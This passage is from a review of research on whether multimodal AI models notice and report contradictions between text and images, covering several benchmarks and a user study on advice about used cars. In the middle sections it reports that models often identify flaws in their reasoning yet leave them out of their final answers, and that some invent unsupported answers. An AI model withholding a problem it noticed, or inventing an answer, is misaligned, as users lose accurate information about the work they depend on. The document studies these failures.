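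The team's remedy is to train the model on examples that each pair a text task with an unrelated image task and ask for answers to both. The examples contain no deliberate conflicts. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on them reduced the attention imbalance by 34% and doubled the model's detection of conflicts between text and images. Training on the same tasks as separate examples helped very little. The result is promising because the data are easy to produce, but doubling the detection rate still leaves most conflicts unreported unless the original rate was above 25%.

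### Errors planted in web pages and slides

*Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors planted in 534 web pages, slides and posters. On one shopping page, for example, the brand is "IKEA AB" in one place but Lorell in the rest of the page. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 51.4% of the errors, GPT-4o found 33.1%, and four small open models found 14% to 18%. Accuracy fell sharply on pages with more elements.

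Real documents also contain inconsistencies. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 of them from 353 papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and mismatches between a figure and the text are among the most common.

The models tested on MMIR were told that there was an error to find, but an agent at work usually gets no such warning. In the follow-up *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 272 contradictions from the MMIR material into ordinary tasks that relied on the contradictory element. They counted how often a model raised the problem unprompted, then asked it directly whether the page contained a contradiction relevant to the task.

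| Model | Raised the contradiction unprompted | Said there was one when asked |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 28.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 3.3% |

The researchers conclude that models often have the necessary skills but don't use them unless asked. The figures for o3 fit this conclusion, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL did worse on contradictions when asked directly. The correct answer to the direct question was always "yes", so the scores in the second column partly depend on how readily a model says yes.

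There is better evidence that GPT-4o detected contradictions that it did not report. When the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, GPT-4o identified the contradiction 37.5 percentage points more often in its reasoning than in its answer, and o3 did so 34.9 points more often. The small open models showed little or no gap.

Yan and colleagues also required the models to ask the user a clarifying question. This raised accuracy above 94% for o3 and 96% for GPT-4o over the full set of 654 tasks, which also includes missing objects, ambiguous references and impossible requests. However, all the tasks were flawed, so a question was always appropriate, whereas asking before every task in ordinary use would annoy users. Letting GPT-4o choose whether to ask or answer, which is closer to ordinary use, raised its accuracy by 22.8 points.

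### Newer models and false alarms

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer models on 3,146 flawed questions, mostly from science and mathematics, without hinting that anything was wrong. A model got credit only for explicitly pointing out a problem, not for silently correcting it. The study also measured false alarms for seven of the models on 639 sound questions.

| Model | Flagged text against image | Flagged text against text | Flagged image against image | False alarms |
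|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.1% | 49.5% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 83.1% | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8% | 41.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.2% | 24.8% | 3.5% | not measured |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 15.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Average of all fourteen | 30.7% | 39.0% | 12.4% | – |

On average, models flagged fewer than a third of the contradictions between text and image. Gemini 3 Pro, however, flagged most of them with few false alarms. It also flagged conflicts between text and image more often than conflicts between two texts, whereas Wu and colleagues found the reverse. The comparison is less direct here because the questions differ across the three kinds of conflict.

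Conflicts between two images were the hardest to detect, but the models in the earlier study had little trouble with them. The way the images were made probably explains much of this difference. Li's team edited one important detail of the original image, while Wu's team generated a new image.

When conflicts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. If one question in a hundred contained a contradiction between text and image, then at the rates in the table, Gemini 3 Pro's warnings would be right about 36% of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B's less than 4% of the time. A user who sees mostly false warnings may stop reading them. About half of the 2,079 questions in the benchmark *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) are answerable, so that a model cannot do well by always declining.

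Li and colleagues also compared reasoning with answers in five models. On average, 46% of the flaws a model identified in its reasoning did not appear in its answer. The share was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Gemini 3 Pro and 68% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. In a smaller test with 120 questions, raising Claude's reasoning effort from low to high lowered the share from 27% to 19%.

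The researchers say the models suppress what they have noticed to comply with the request, but the data show only that the warning is missing, not why. A model may have corrected the error without saying so, or decided that it did not matter. Either way, the user gets an answer with no sign of the problem. All the models in the study date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### Declining to answer and inventing an answer

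A model that does not give the correct answer may have declined to answer or given a false one. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) separates these outcomes for systems that retrieve text and images before answering a question. Its benchmark has 3,768 items based on charts and exam questions. Across four conditions, the correct answer is supported by both sources, only the image, only the text, or neither.

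Conflicting evidence lowered the accuracy of four open models by 17 to 46 percentage points relative to agreeing evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B invented an unsupported answer in 51.9%. Catapang argues that combining both responses into one hallucination score hides an important difference.

The gate example shows why. Suppose two agents each fail to give the right answer in 50 of 100 conflicts. The first declines to answer 40 times and invents an answer 10 times, while the second declines 10 times and invents one 40 times. Both would have a combined score of 50%. If declining leads to a five-minute call and an invented answer wastes an hour, the first agent's failures take up 800 minutes and the second's take up 2,450.

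When one source supports the right answer and the model has good reason to trust that source, the model should use it rather than decline. When neither source supports the right answer, the model should decline unless it already knows the answer. Qwen3-VL-4B's overall abstention rate of 31.7% therefore doesn't show whether it declined in the right cases. Judging that requires the abstention rate for each of these conditions and for cases where both sources agree.

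Declining also leaves the conflict for someone else to resolve. An agent can sometimes resolve it by looking again, as the consistency gate for screen agents does when it searches the screenshot for the right button. A general instruction to be sceptical, like the instructions to distrust tools, gives the agent no new evidence.

### What people do with separate advice

A system can also show users what each modality suggests and let them judge the conflict themselves. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant looked at the photos, specifications and asking prices of 16 cars and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

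GPT-5.1 supplied the advice. The researchers asked it to assess each car once from the photos, once from the specifications and once from both together. All participants saw the combined advice, but only half also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also received written explanations.

The combined advice was right for 75% of the cars, both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not predict whether the advice was correct, and any effect of agreement on participants came from how they interpreted it.

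| Photo and specification assessments | Followed correct advice: hidden → shown | Overruled wrong advice: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |
| All cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Across all cars, showing people the separate assessments made them follow correct advice more often. But it also made them follow wrong advice more often, in 64.2% of cases instead of 58.1%. Almost all of the change came from cars for which the two assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree made no measurable difference, although disagreement was supposed to help people catch errors.

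The share of correct decisions rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Any such gain would depend on the advice being better than the participants' own judgement. The four groups decided correctly in 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, so all of them would have done better by always following the advice. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, showing separate assessments would lower the share of correct decisions once the system's accuracy fell below about 55%.

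Written explanations had a similar effect on correct advice, which people followed in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. The explanations did not help people detect wrong advice either. Participants overruled it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The participants' trust in agreement would often be reasonable outside the experiment. If two independent assessments are each right 75% of the time and both say a price is too high, there is a 90% chance they are right. If they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. In the experiment, however, the same model produced both assessments and saw the asking price each time, so the two could easily share the same mistake. The researchers had also deliberately removed any link between agreement and accuracy.

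The experiment does not show that people would ignore disagreement if it reliably predicted errors. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn what a disagreement meant. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked at the separate assessments. The evidence on wrong advice comes from only 16 cars, eight with agreeing assessments and eight with conflicting ones.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining why they conflict and what this means for the reliability of the advice. They did not test these changes. In the warehouse example, the dispatcher might read that the photo shows a closed gate but is forty minutes old, and that the caretaker wrote two minutes ago that the gate was open. The dispatcher could then decide whether to trust the newer message or call before sending the van.
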